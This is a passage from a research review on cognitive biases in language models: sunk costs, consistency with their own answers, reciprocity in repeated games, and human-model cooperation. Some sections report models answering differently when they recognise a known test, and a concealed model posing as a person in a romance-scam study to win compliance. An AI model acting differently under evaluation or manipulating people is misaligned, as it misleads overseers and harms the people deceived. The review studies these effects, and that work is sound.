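For GPT-5.1, the experiment effectively compared no reasoning with a small, fixed amount. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had no option to turn reasoning off and often exceeded the lowest limit, so Kraishan logged the tokens each model used and based the analysis on those. A few hundred extra tokens didn't make the models less biased, but we can infer little from this about much longer reasoning. With five scenarios per bias, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect.

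### Sunk costs without a personal choice

Models also seem to resist the sunk-cost fallacy when asked only whether to continue a project. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about failing projects, with and without a sentence about earlier investment. In people, that sentence raises the rate of continuing by about 35 points. In gpt-oss-120B, it changed the rate by no more than 1.9 points in any of 12 conditions.

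However, the prompts made the right answer obvious by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If the model almost always followed this advice, a weak sunk-cost effect would not have shown up in the results.

Bose also tested whether naming the effect under study would make the model reproduce the well-known result. It did for Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people repeat a group's obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt left out the experiment's name, but conformed in 83.3% of trials when the prompt included it. Naming the sunk-cost effect made no difference. A model may have learned that sunk costs should be ignored, whereas descriptions of Asch's experiment mostly emphasise that people conform.

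In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six models answered questions as particular people would. All except DeepSeek V4-Flash showed a reversed sunk-cost effect. One of these five, gpt-oss-120B, had shown no effect in either direction in Bose's experiment, so the result seems to depend on the task.

### Persisting over many steps

Abandoning a line of work partway through is a harder test for an agent than answering a question about a failing project. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a search tool and questions about fictional people and organisations. Before an agent began, they filled its context with ten searches that followed a dead end. They recorded whether it switched to a productive line of search within its 12 remaining actions.

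Any long history might distract an agent, so Xiao and Yu also tested a neutral history of about the same length. Compared with this control, the dead-end history reduced switching in eight of nine models. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points in seven of them and 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next. Qwen3-Next switched in every trial with no history, in 87% with the neutral history and in 23.5% with the dead-end history.

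This looks like persisting with a failing choice because of the effort already spent, but it doesn't seem to depend on who did the earlier work. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu summarised the same ten steps and attributed them either to the agent or to a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching for any of ten models. Qwen3-Next was 8 points more likely to persist with the other assistant's work than with its own, but this difference was not significant. By contrast, Gemma's choice-supportive bias disappeared when its visible answer was attributed to another model.

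Persisting may also have been a reasonable response to the prompt. After the ten searches, the user's message asked the agent to continue investigating from where it had left off. With the dead-end history, following that instruction literally meant searching further along the dead end, whereas the neutral history had no such path to follow. The agent was also never told that the path led nowhere, so it may have expected the next search to succeed.

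*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured persistence in a task that psychologists designed to study sunk costs. Agents worked towards a goal over several steps and could abandon it for a better one. People tend to persist long after switching would be better. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, while GPT-5 persisted more and completed fewer goals as a result. When GPT-5 switched, it chose as well as people did, so poor judgment about the alternatives probably doesn't explain its lower score. Its persistence could come from a tendency to continue the pattern of actions in its context, even if it gives no extra weight to a goal for having chosen it.

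## What could cause these patterns, and which tests tell the causes apart

GPT-5 may persist with a goal because it continues the pattern of actions in its context, or because it learned to persist from human writing. Behaviour alone rarely reveals the cause, since different causes can lead to the same choice. The patterns in the earlier sections have five plausible causes: imitation of human text, later training on human approval, continuation of whatever the context contains, acting out a role or experiment the model recognises, and calculation of future gain. Several may operate at once.

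### Five possible causes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. People return favours and defend their opinions in letters, novels and online arguments, so a model could pick up both habits by imitation. If so, the habits should be present by the end of pretraining and persist when the story or wording changes. They should also resemble the human versions in detail. For example, the model should stick to its own statements more strongly than to someone else's.

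Lehr doubts that this explains GPT-4o's essays about Putin. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), he argues that cognitive dissonance, unlike biases about social groups, is not known to be embedded in language. But a model would not need examples of dissonance to learn the pattern, because someone who praises a politician in one paragraph usually keeps praising him in the next, and ordinary prose has many such cases.

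After pretraining, developers usually train a model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' tendency to agree with users to this training. Such a model might grant a request after a favour, or rate Putin highly after a user has supplied an essay praising him. If training on human feedback is the cause, the bias should be weak or absent in the base model, which has only been pretrained. It should also be strongest towards the user, because the training rewards pleasing users.

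A simpler explanation is that the model continues the patterns in its context. Praise makes more praise likely, and a run of button presses makes another press likely, no matter who produced them or why. A model's answer can depend on how its context is arranged even when it has made no earlier choice. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first, although by Bayes' rule the order should make no difference. The effect also appeared in people, and it was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o.

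But continuation can't be the only influence. In Coppolillo and colleagues' study, agents had contexts full of arguments for one side of a political question, many of which they had written themselves, and still drifted to the other side.

A model may also recognise a situation, such as a famous textbook experiment or the role of the executive with stock options in a failing division, and imitate the behaviour that goes with it. Unlike a general habit learned from human text, this imitation should disappear when researchers disguise the experiment.

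Recognising a test can change a model's answers, but the effect varies by model and test. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* compared models' answers to health questionnaires they could recognise with their answers to ones they could not. The GPT-4o models' answers shifted a lot on the mental health questionnaires and little on one about drinking, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 showed the opposite pattern. Bose found that naming the experiment made gpt-oss-120B conform in Asch's task but did not change its response to sunk costs.

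The explanation that models calculate future gain applies mainly to games, where it predicts that they will stop reciprocating in an announced last round. Gemini 3 Pro's play in Affonso's study fits this prediction, but Claude Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation does not. Future gain also can't explain why Gemma kept an answer about the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, because no later payoff depended on that answer.

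### Tests and predictions

The table shows what should happen to a bias in each test if a single cause were responsible for it. A dash means that the cause leads to no clear prediction.

| Test | Human text | Approval training | Context | Recognised role or experiment | Future gain | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the earlier text to another author | Weaker | — | No change | Weaker | — | Yes, with conflicting results |
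| Hide the earlier text | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Yes, for factual answers |
| Remove the offer of a choice but keep the tone | Weaker | No change | No change | Weaker | No change | No, the essay study changed both |
| Announce the last round | Weaker | No change | No change | Weaker | Gone in that round | Yes, in several games |
| Disguise a famous experiment | No change | No change | No change | Gone | No change | Partly for games and obedience, not for essays |
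| Allow longer reasoning | — | — | — | — | Gone in a known last round | Yes, for games and investments |
| Use the base model | Still there | Gone | Still there | Still there | — | Only for other biases |

Hiding the earlier text can rule out errors like those in Tran's experiment, which continue without the text. It can't tell apart the possible causes of these patterns, because they all depend on what the model can read.

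It takes several tests to identify imitation of human text as the cause. Changing the author of the earlier text helps distinguish imitation from simple continuation, disguising the experiment helps distinguish it from recognition of the experiment, and testing the base model helps distinguish it from the effects of approval training. The prediction about choice is also uncertain, because the large replication of the essay experiment found no reliable effect of choice in people.

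Disguises so far have been only partial. For example, a model can still recognise the prisoner's dilemma by its payoffs when the options have neutral labels, such as the F and J used by Akata and colleagues. Longer reasoning is a weak test outside games because it could help a model either resist a bias or recall the textbook result. In Kraishan's study, it made no reliable difference.

### Before and after fine-tuning

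Comparing a base model with its trained version can mislead us about where a bias comes from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, before and after fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of instructions and good answers.

The scores below run from −1 to 1, and positive scores are in the direction expected from people. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is.

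| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models had almost no bias, so fine-tuning appears to have created it. To check this, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each of the two base models on the other's instruction examples as well as its own. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases, 30 of them from the same collection as Kraishan's escalation questions. If the instructions were the main source of the biases, models fine-tuned on the same instructions should have had similar biases.

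The models generally resembled those with the same pretraining more than those with the same instructions. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are closer to each other than to outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by instructions. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

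Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the biases and fine-tuning makes them more apparent. This is weak evidence that the biases come from imitating human text rather than from later training. A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so even the better grouping was loose. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture as well as in the text they learned from. The fine-tuning used example answers, not people's ratings of the model's own answers, so the experiment did not test training on human approval.

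Chance also affected the results. The researchers fine-tuned their own versions of the models, whose average scores correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5), partly because the researchers used a less compute-intensive training method and, for T5, less data. Some biases were near zero after one training run and much larger after another. A small difference between two commercial models could therefore be due to chance variation in training.

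No one seems to have tried the same swap with the biases in the earlier sections. A study could fine-tune two base models on each other's instruction data, then measure how often they cooperate in the last round or keep a visible answer. Adding a version trained on human approval would show whether that stage changes the results.

### The model's own words and other people's

The results conflict on whether authorship matters. Cummins and colleagues found that ratings of Putin shifted in the essay's direction no matter who had written it, but Gemma stopped favouring a visible answer once the prompt credited it to another model.

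Much of this conflict may come from the amount of content in the earlier text. An essay of 600 words contains arguments and praise or criticism, all of which could influence a later rating. The letter "a" contains no information about a latitude. Suppose that

total shift = effect of the content + extra effect of being the author.

With a single letter, the first term is close to zero, so nearly the whole shift must come from authorship. With an essay, the first term could be large enough to hide the effect of authorship.

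For example, suppose an essay's content moves the model's rating by 3 points, and the model having written the essay adds 0.2. The rating will move by 3.2 points after the model's own essay and by 3 points after the user's. An experiment will easily detect both shifts, but it may miss the difference between them. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the experiment needs about 100 conversations per author for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

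The studies also differed in who the other author was. In Cummins and colleagues' study it was the user, and a user who supplies an essay praising Putin may seem to want a favourable rating. The model's ratings could then follow the user's essay because of approval training and its own essay because of a consistency bias. In Kumaran and colleagues' study it was another model, whose accuracy was described in the prompt as unknown.

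The measures and models may matter too. A rating on a seven-point scale can move a little, while a choice between two latitudes either changes or doesn't. A latitude also has a correct value, which the model may partly know. GPT-4o kept nearly all its visible answers when it received no advice, but the author swap was tested on Gemma, so GPT-4o might have kept another model's answers as well.

One experiment could decide between these readings by varying both the stated author and the amount of content. Researchers would invent a mayor, write a short description of her record, and have a model produce favourable and hostile texts about her. Some texts would be full essays and others only a rating, such as 6 out of 7. Researchers would then put each text into a new conversation, labelled either as the model's own earlier reply or as a reply from another model given the same description. Neither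 label would mention accuracy. Finally, the model would rate the mayor.

The authorship effect is the gap between average ratings after favourable and hostile texts attributed to the model, minus the same gap for texts attributed to another model. For example, if the averages are 5.4 and 2.6 for texts attributed to the model, and 5.2 and 2.8 for texts attributed to another model, the gaps are 2.8 and 2.4, so the authorship effect is 0.4 points.

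| Explanation | Authorship effect after an essay | Authorship effect after a bare rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only the content matters | None | None |
| A model's own words always get extra weight | Present | Present |
| An essay's content drowns out its author | Very small | Present |

The test in the last row would reconcile the two studies. Researchers could also run conversations that attribute the same texts to the user. If ratings followed the texts more closely when they were attributed to the user than to another model, agreement with users would be a likely reason for part of Cummins and colleagues' result. Testing both Gemma and an OpenAI model would show whether the studies conflict partly because they used different models.

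### Context effects and psychological descriptions

Lehr and colleagues treated a context effect as a rival to the idea that GPT-4o has something like a self. Cummins and colleagues also object to this framing, arguing that the context window "is a fact, not a rival hypothesis", because every effect in a language model works through its context. On their view, talk of a self is an attempt to explain, at a different level, why one particular context effect occurs.

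This is correct if "context effect" means only that the output depends on the text in the context, which no experiment could disprove. But Lehr and colleagues were testing a narrower claim, that favourable text raises later ratings by the same amount whether or not the model had a choice. An experiment could disprove that claim, so it is a real alternative to an explanation based on choice. Cummins and colleagues also need a narrow claim when they use the user's essays as evidence against dissonance, because under the broad meaning their comparison couldn't be evidence against any explanation.

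Lehr accepts part of the narrow explanation. He told the Harvard Gazette that it makes sense for praise in the context to lead to more praise later, but that this doesn't explain why the effects were much larger when GPT-4o seemed to have a choice. "Much larger" is an exaggeration, since the shifts were only about a third larger with a choice than under orders, but the presence of praise alone still doesn't explain the difference.

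A psychological description is useful if it predicts behaviour in situations that look different on the surface. "Models are committed to their own choices" has not done so thus far. Authorship mattered for Gemma's latitudes but made no detectable difference to Xiao and Yu's search agents, and models abandoned bad business decisions slightly more readily when the decisions were supposedly their own.

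In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue that models generalise to text worded like their training data, but not necessarily to situations with a similar meaning. A model could therefore reproduce a well-known result but fail when small changes in wording alter what the question means.

To test this, they took 30 short moral scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models. The table shows three of the changes, with average ratings before and after.

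| Original and reworded scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, or to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully, or rightfully, convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats, or rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded items was 0.54 for people, 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and 0.99 for GPT-4o mini. It was 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.83 for Centaur, which is that Llama model fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. After correction for multiple comparisons, the Llama and Centaur correlations did not differ significantly from the human one, but a separate regression test found that both models differed from people.

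People's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated about equally with GPT-4o mini's ratings of them (0.53) and with people's ratings of the original scenarios (0.54). A researcher could therefore have predicted human reactions to the new scenarios just as well by reusing the old human data. Centaur's extra training did not improve its predictions either, as its correlation with people was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for Llama.

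The title's claim is broader than this evidence. The four models are now old, and newer ones may well distinguish shaming from shaving. The prompts also included example scenarios with ratings, which might have influenced the models' answers. Finally, the study tests whether models resemble people, and a model could have a strong consistency bias that differs from the human one.

However, the method Schröder and colleagues used would be useful for studying reciprocity. They kept most of the words and changed the meaning, which is the reverse of a disguised experiment. Researchers could write a prompt that reads like the prisoner's dilemma but has payoffs that make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. If a model told to maximise its score still defected, it would probably be responding to the familiar wording.

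Some critics reject all psychological descriptions of language models, a position that *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls deflationism. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) responds to the claims that a model is "just a next-token predictor" and that it is "just a machine".

They answer the first objection by arguing that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but it would be silly to dismiss human thought for that reason. A model that predicts human writing well may have to represent the aims of the people who wrote it. Most current models have also had other training, so calling them just next-token predictors is often inaccurate. They answer the second objection by pointing out that scientists once attributed emotion and self-awareness only to humans and later found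 it useful to attribute them to animals.

Hussain and colleagues also criticise people who say models only reproduce memorised patterns but don't show how much the models rely on memory. Their criticism applies to the suggestion that GPT-4o was copying textbook accounts of dissonance.

They do not answer Schröder and colleagues' case, though. They set aside whether models think as people do, and they exempt both kinds of work that case relies on, which are studies of particular failures and theoretical arguments that separate form from meaning.

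In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the much stronger position that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. They reject arguments that start from low-level details of computation. Even if they are right, tests would still have to separate the causes in the table. An agent with beliefs could rate Putin more highly because it had praised him, because it had just read praise of him, or because it recognised the experiment.

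### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for a bias in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model predicts its next word. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, after measuring the behaviour of both models and GPT-4o mini. They studied four families of bias: errors of judgment (including sunk costs), effects of how information is presented, social stereotypes, and response habits such as choosing the first option.

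Instructions meant to reduce bias worked well on response habits. A measure of how consistent answers stayed when the options were reordered rose by 40.5 percentage points. But on judgment, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, so a warning in the prompt may fail to protect an agent from a sunk-cost error. These results combine sunk costs with other biases, though, such as the influence of an irrelevant number.

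The scoring of the judgment questions is also a problem. In the tests of the models' internals, Huang and colleagues counted an answer as biased if it differed in either direction from the answer to the neutral version of the question. A model that overcorrected for sunk costs would count as biased, just like one that kept paying for a failing project.

To look for the biases inside the models, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that sort activations into two groups. The first probes were more than 99% accurate, but they had only learned to detect whether the prompt contained a warning against bias. In a second version, both prompts contained guidance of similar form, one encouraging the model to rely on a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. These probes averaged 97.8% accuracy.

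Huang and colleagues conclude that models represent biases in a form that a simple classifier can separate, but the labels recorded which guidance the model had received, not whether its answer was biased. The two versions of the guidance still differed in wording, for example in whether earlier cases "often provide reliable indicators" or "do not reliably predict" the future. High accuracy shows that the activations reflect this difference, not that they represent the bias itself.

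Steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes, lowered the bias scores by 26% to 32%. The method replaced each activation *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *v* is the average difference between activations under the two kinds of guidance and *α* is the strength of the change.

Random directions worked about as well as learned ones. At a strength of 1.5, the learned direction lowered Llama's judgment score by 0.121 and random directions lowered it by 0.111. None of the eight comparisons was significant, and in three of them the random directions did slightly better. The paper nevertheless calls the learned directions' advantage systematic. The results fit the simpler explanation that any sufficiently large disturbance makes a model respond less to the biasing material.

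Such a disturbance can also damage the model. The abstract reports the 26–32% reduction alongside negligible loss of ability for Llama. According to the appendix, however, Llama kept its ability at a steering strength of 0.1, where bias fell by only 5–9%. The larger reductions required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0, and in preliminary tests, accuracy on simple factual questions fell to zero at strengths of 1 or more. Qwen lost an average of 19 points across 25 benchmarks when the researchers steered it against judgment biases.

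A probe for consistency bias would need labels based on what the model did. Researchers could show a model the same earlier answer, labelled either as its own or as another model's, then find the part of the activations that tracks this difference and change only that part. If the model stopped favouring its own answers but kept its accuracy on other questions, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, this would be good evidence that the author label causes the bias.

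## Effects on cooperation and manipulation between models and people

A model that responds in kind to good and bad treatment can help or harm its partner, whatever the cause. Two such agents may cooperate for a long time, but they may also keep punishing each other for a defection that neither intended.

### A mistaken defection

Suppose two tit-for-tat players have the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and cooperate for four rounds. In round 5, agent A means to cooperate but defects, perhaps because the software misreads its reply.

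| Round | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | C | D | C | D | C |
| Agent B | C | C | D | C | D |

Each agent copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

A second mistake is as likely to leave both agents defecting as to restore cooperation. If mistakes are rare but never stop, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half taking turns defecting, and a quarter in mutual defection. Each agent then averages 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose at random.

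Two grim-trigger players do much worse. B defects from round 6 on and A from round 7 on, so from then on both earn 1 point a round. In a 20-round game, each ends with 31 points. Two tit-for-tat players would earn 52 each after the same mistake, and 60 without it.

Occasional forgiveness prevents most of the loss. Suppose each player forgives a third of the other's defections by cooperating anyway. Mutual cooperation resumes as soon as one of them forgives, so a mistake leads to two retaliations on average. The pair loses 1 point in the round with the mistake and 1 in each round with a retaliation, because the two players together earn 5 points in those rounds instead of 6. The total loss is about 3 points, compared with 16 for the tit-for-tat pair in the 20-round game.

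Forgiveness lowers a player's score against an exploiter. A player who forgives a third of the time earns 0.67 points a round against a partner that always defects, instead of 1, and the partner earns 2.33. Forgiving more often than this would also reward occasional defection. If *g* is the chance of forgiveness, a partner that defects once gains 2 points and then loses an average of 3(1 − *g*) points in the next round, which is a net gain when *g* is above one third.

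Some current models seem to forgive much less than that. In Affonso's study, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5% of defections. Two agents that forgave at this rate would retaliate about 21 times on average after one mistake. However, many of those defections came from scripts that defected persistently, so refusing to cooperate was sensible.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a laboratory experiment with 234 participants, most of whom played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When participants could not chat with it, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it kept punishing until the game ended. People punished less often and for only 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. The games lasted about five rounds on average, so punishing until the end could mean just two or three rounds.

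### People with a model as their partner

People may also return favours to machines. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had people search for information on a computer and then do some work for either the same computer or a different one. People did more work for the computer that had helped them. It could not reward them afterwards, so this fits the definition of a reciprocity bias. The effect might be stronger with language models, which are far more conversational, or weaker because people are now much more used to computers.

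Recent experiments mostly measure cooperation with a model, not repayment of a favour. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five one-shot games. ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of the other participant, who still received the money. When people knew that ChatGPT was deciding, 62% trusted their partner in a simple trust game, compared with 74% when a person was deciding. They also returned about 8% less when ChatGPT, rather than a person, had decided to trust them.

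Weaker reciprocity doesn't seem to explain these differences. Participants responded to ChatGPT's intentions almost as much as to another person's (0.62 and 0.63 on Dvorak and colleagues' index). But they expected less kindness from ChatGPT and reported caring less about equality when it made the decision.

*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a partner's label separately from its behaviour. Thirty people each played three prisoner's dilemmas of 50 rounds. They were told that one opponent was a person, one a rule-based program and one a language model, but GPT-4 Turbo made the choices in all three games. Afterwards, 26 of the 30 reported rewarding or punishing the supposed language model more often than the supposed rule-based program.

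The table compares how often people cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. For Anwar and Georgalos, it covers the two groups that could chat with their partner before every round.

| Experiment | People compared | Partner described as a person | Partner described as a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues, one round | 1,936 | 56% | 49% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 50 rounds | 30 | 54% | 48% |
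| Anwar and Georgalos, repeated games with chat | 108 | About 77% | 85% |

Chat could explain why the last row differs from the others. Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before each game raised the rate to 84%, and more conversations added less than one percentage point. Anwar and Georgalos had no group in which people played each other without chat, so their experiment can't show whether chat removed a reluctance to cooperate with machines.

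The two groups in that row differed in more than the label. People had 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2, partly to allow for its delays, and 40 seconds with another person. The groups played in different laboratories, and GPT-5.2 began with cooperation more reliably than people did. The gap was only marginally significant and by the last three games was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people were using. Tit-for-tat best described 40% of those who played another person and none of those who played GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation best described 15% of those who played another person and 40% of those who played GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that people reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with the model.

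The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks from the percentages. A player who retaliates against defection and a player who always cooperates make the same choices until their partner defects. Only 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection, because the model rarely defected first. Many of the people who played with it may therefore have been reciprocators who had no reason to retaliate. The difference in tit-for-tat was statistically significant, but the difference in unconditional cooperation was not (p = 0.06).

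Labels matter less in some group settings. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behaviour predicted people's cooperation, but the human or AI label did not. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), people who reached a deal kept about as many points with a partner labelled AI as with one labelled human. The estimated difference was 0.18 points, with a 95% interval that narrowly included zero.

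### When people don't know who their partner is

Dvorak and colleagues found that people's choices benefited the players less when the partner was ChatGPT, but this drop disappeared when the model's involvement was hidden. Their payoff index, which summarises these benefits, was 0.69 with a known human partner and 0.65 with ChatGPT. It was 0.71 when people didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, even though they expected others to use the model. Participants also handed decisions to ChatGPT slightly more often when their partner would not find out (41% compared with 38%). A user may therefore gain from keeping a model's role secret.

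Akata and colleagues (2025) told 195 people that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent. All of them played with GPT-4, for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a coordination game. For one group, the researchers had GPT-4 predict the person's next move before choosing its own.

The prediction step slightly increased mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The regression coefficient was 0.24, which probably means that the odds of both players cooperating were about 1.3 times as high. People's scores in that game did not change significantly. People were more likely to believe that GPT-4 was human when it used the prediction step. Since nobody played a real person, the experiment can't show whether people reciprocate less with a model, but it suggests that a small change to the model's prompt can affect how people play.

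### Influence on a model

Anyone who writes the early part of a conversation can influence a model's later answers. Meincke and colleagues showed this with earlier agreement and, to a lesser extent, a prior favour. Cummins and colleagues showed it with essays about Putin.

Other agents can have the same kind of influence. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* describes earlier research in which agents often treated everything their peers wrote as equally credible unless the researchers prompted them to be sceptical. An agent could therefore treat another agent's error as evidence. Barkett and colleagues report that pairs of equal agents almost always escalated a bad investment. This would be a serious case, but their scoring is too unclear to rely on the result.

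A model's earlier statements do not fully determine what it does next. Anwar and Georgalos report that when players could chat before every round, they carried out only half of their 108 threats to punish a defection. GPT-5.2 must have made most of these threats, although the abstract attributes the result to the human participants. People made such threats in only 1.6% of 849 conversations, or about 14 times. GPT-5.2 evidently often announced a punishment and then cooperated anyway.

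Reciprocity can also be exploited directly. A partner who expects a model to return cooperation in an announced last round can defect in that round and earn 5 points instead of 3. Claude Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation in Affonso's games would make it vulnerable to this. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people did most of the exploiting. When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the person had defected first in 82% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the chat condition.

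### Influence on people

A model can also gain influence over a person by building rapport. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 people exchanged messages with a human partner and with a language model that posed as a person. They trusted the model more and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Forty-six percent complied with the model's request, significantly more than complied with the human partner's. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 could identify which one.

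This is evidence that a concealed model can get people to comply, but not that they were repaying a favour. They may have complied because the model replied faster or wrote more engaging messages. The sample was also small, so one unengaging human partner could have affected the comparison.

People can feel close to a model even when they know it is a model. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with about 100 people in each. In the third, participants filled out a personality questionnaire and then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1, one that imitated their own personality and one that imitated its opposite. They reported feeling more similar to the first version, enjoying it more and being more willing to chat with it again. The tone of their messages also differed between the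 two versions.

Castiello and colleagues' results concern only liking, because they did not ask anyone to reveal a secret, spend money or do the model a favour. A model could plausibly use help or praise to get people to do these things. Regan's soft-drink experiment supports this idea for people, and Fogg and Nass's supports it for simple computers. But neither tested a language model, and recent experiments with models have not isolated the effect of a favour.

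An experiment could test whether people repay a model's help by disclosing personal information. The model would solve a small problem for some users without being asked, then invite them to answer optional personal questions. For other users, a separate program would solve the same problem before the model asked its questions. Everyone would know they were dealing with software. If people answered more questions only when the model asking them had provided the help, repayment would be a better explanation than general gratitude or a good mood.

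### Reviewing an answer without its history

One remedy for a consistency bias is to have the model review its work in a fresh context. For example, after an agent approves an invoice, its software can check the decision by starting a new conversation that includes the invoice and the contract but not the approval. The software can then compare the two decisions and send any disagreement to a person.

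The experiment with shown and hidden answers supports this for Gemma, but Gemma also overreacted to contrary advice when its answer was hidden. The new conversation should therefore contain the evidence but not another agent's verdict. Tran's study of Qwen suggests that a fresh context won't correct an error stored in the model's weights.

Developers can also remove only part of the history. In their first two experiments, Castiello and colleagues limited GPT-4 to its instructions and the last eight turns, so that its assigned personality would not drift towards the participant's language. They did not compare this with a longer history, so it is unclear how much the limit helped. They dropped the limit in the third experiment because they used GPT-4.1, which followed instructions better.

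Deleting an agent's history can cause it to break promises. For example, an agent that no longer has a record of offering a customer a refund may refuse to pay it. The software could keep such commitments in a separate list, without the arguments that led to them, so that the agent can honor the commitments without being influenced by those arguments again.

### Keeping a record of a partner's conduct

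An agent that deals with the same partner repeatedly needs some history. A short record of the partner's actions may be more useful than a long conversation, in which a recent insult or compliment could have too much influence. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2026) formally model how an agent could respond to such a record. "Coopetition" means a relationship that combines cooperation and competition.

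In their model, the agent averages the partner's level of cooperation over the last *k* periods and subtracts a baseline, the level it normally expects. If the difference is *x*, the strength of its response is

*T* × *ρ* × tanh(*κx*).

The agent cooperates more when the result is positive and less when it is negative. The tanh function is roughly proportional to the difference when the difference is small, but it stays between −1 and 1, so even terrible conduct produces only a limited reaction. The constant *κ* sets how steeply the response rises, *ρ* is larger when the agent depends more on the partner, and *T* is the agent's current trust in the partner.

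Suppose the baseline is 0.8 and *κ* is 2. A partner cooperates at 0.8 for four periods and then drops to 0.3. An agent that remembers only the last period has *x* = −0.5, and tanh(−1) is about −0.76. An agent that averages all five periods has *x* = −0.1, and tanh(−0.2) is about −0.20. The longer memory reduces the reaction to a single lapse by about three quarters. It would also make the agent slower to respond to a real change in the partner.

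When trust is low, multiplying by it weakens the response to good conduct as well as to bad, so a partner with a poor record may find it hard to win back cooperation. Trust in this model also falls about three times as fast as it rises.

Pant and Yu simulated their model under 15,625 combinations of settings. Defection led to punishment in all of them, and in 87.9% cooperation recovered as their test of forgiveness required. They also compared the model with the history of Apple's App Store from 2008 to 2024, and it scored 43 out of 51 points. The simulations mainly confirm that the equations behave as Pant and Yu designed them to. Pant and Yu suggest using the model for systems of AI agents, but they have not tested it on language models.

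A language model might also respond to the record differently from the equations. *Social Priors* gave models a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned money fairly. The antisocial version of the model then sent $7.3 out of $10 to an unspecified person but only $3.7 to someone described as an AI assistant user. The prosocial version sent both about $8.6. A good record didn't always outweigh a description of the partner, so developers may need to leave irrelevant descriptions out of the prompt.

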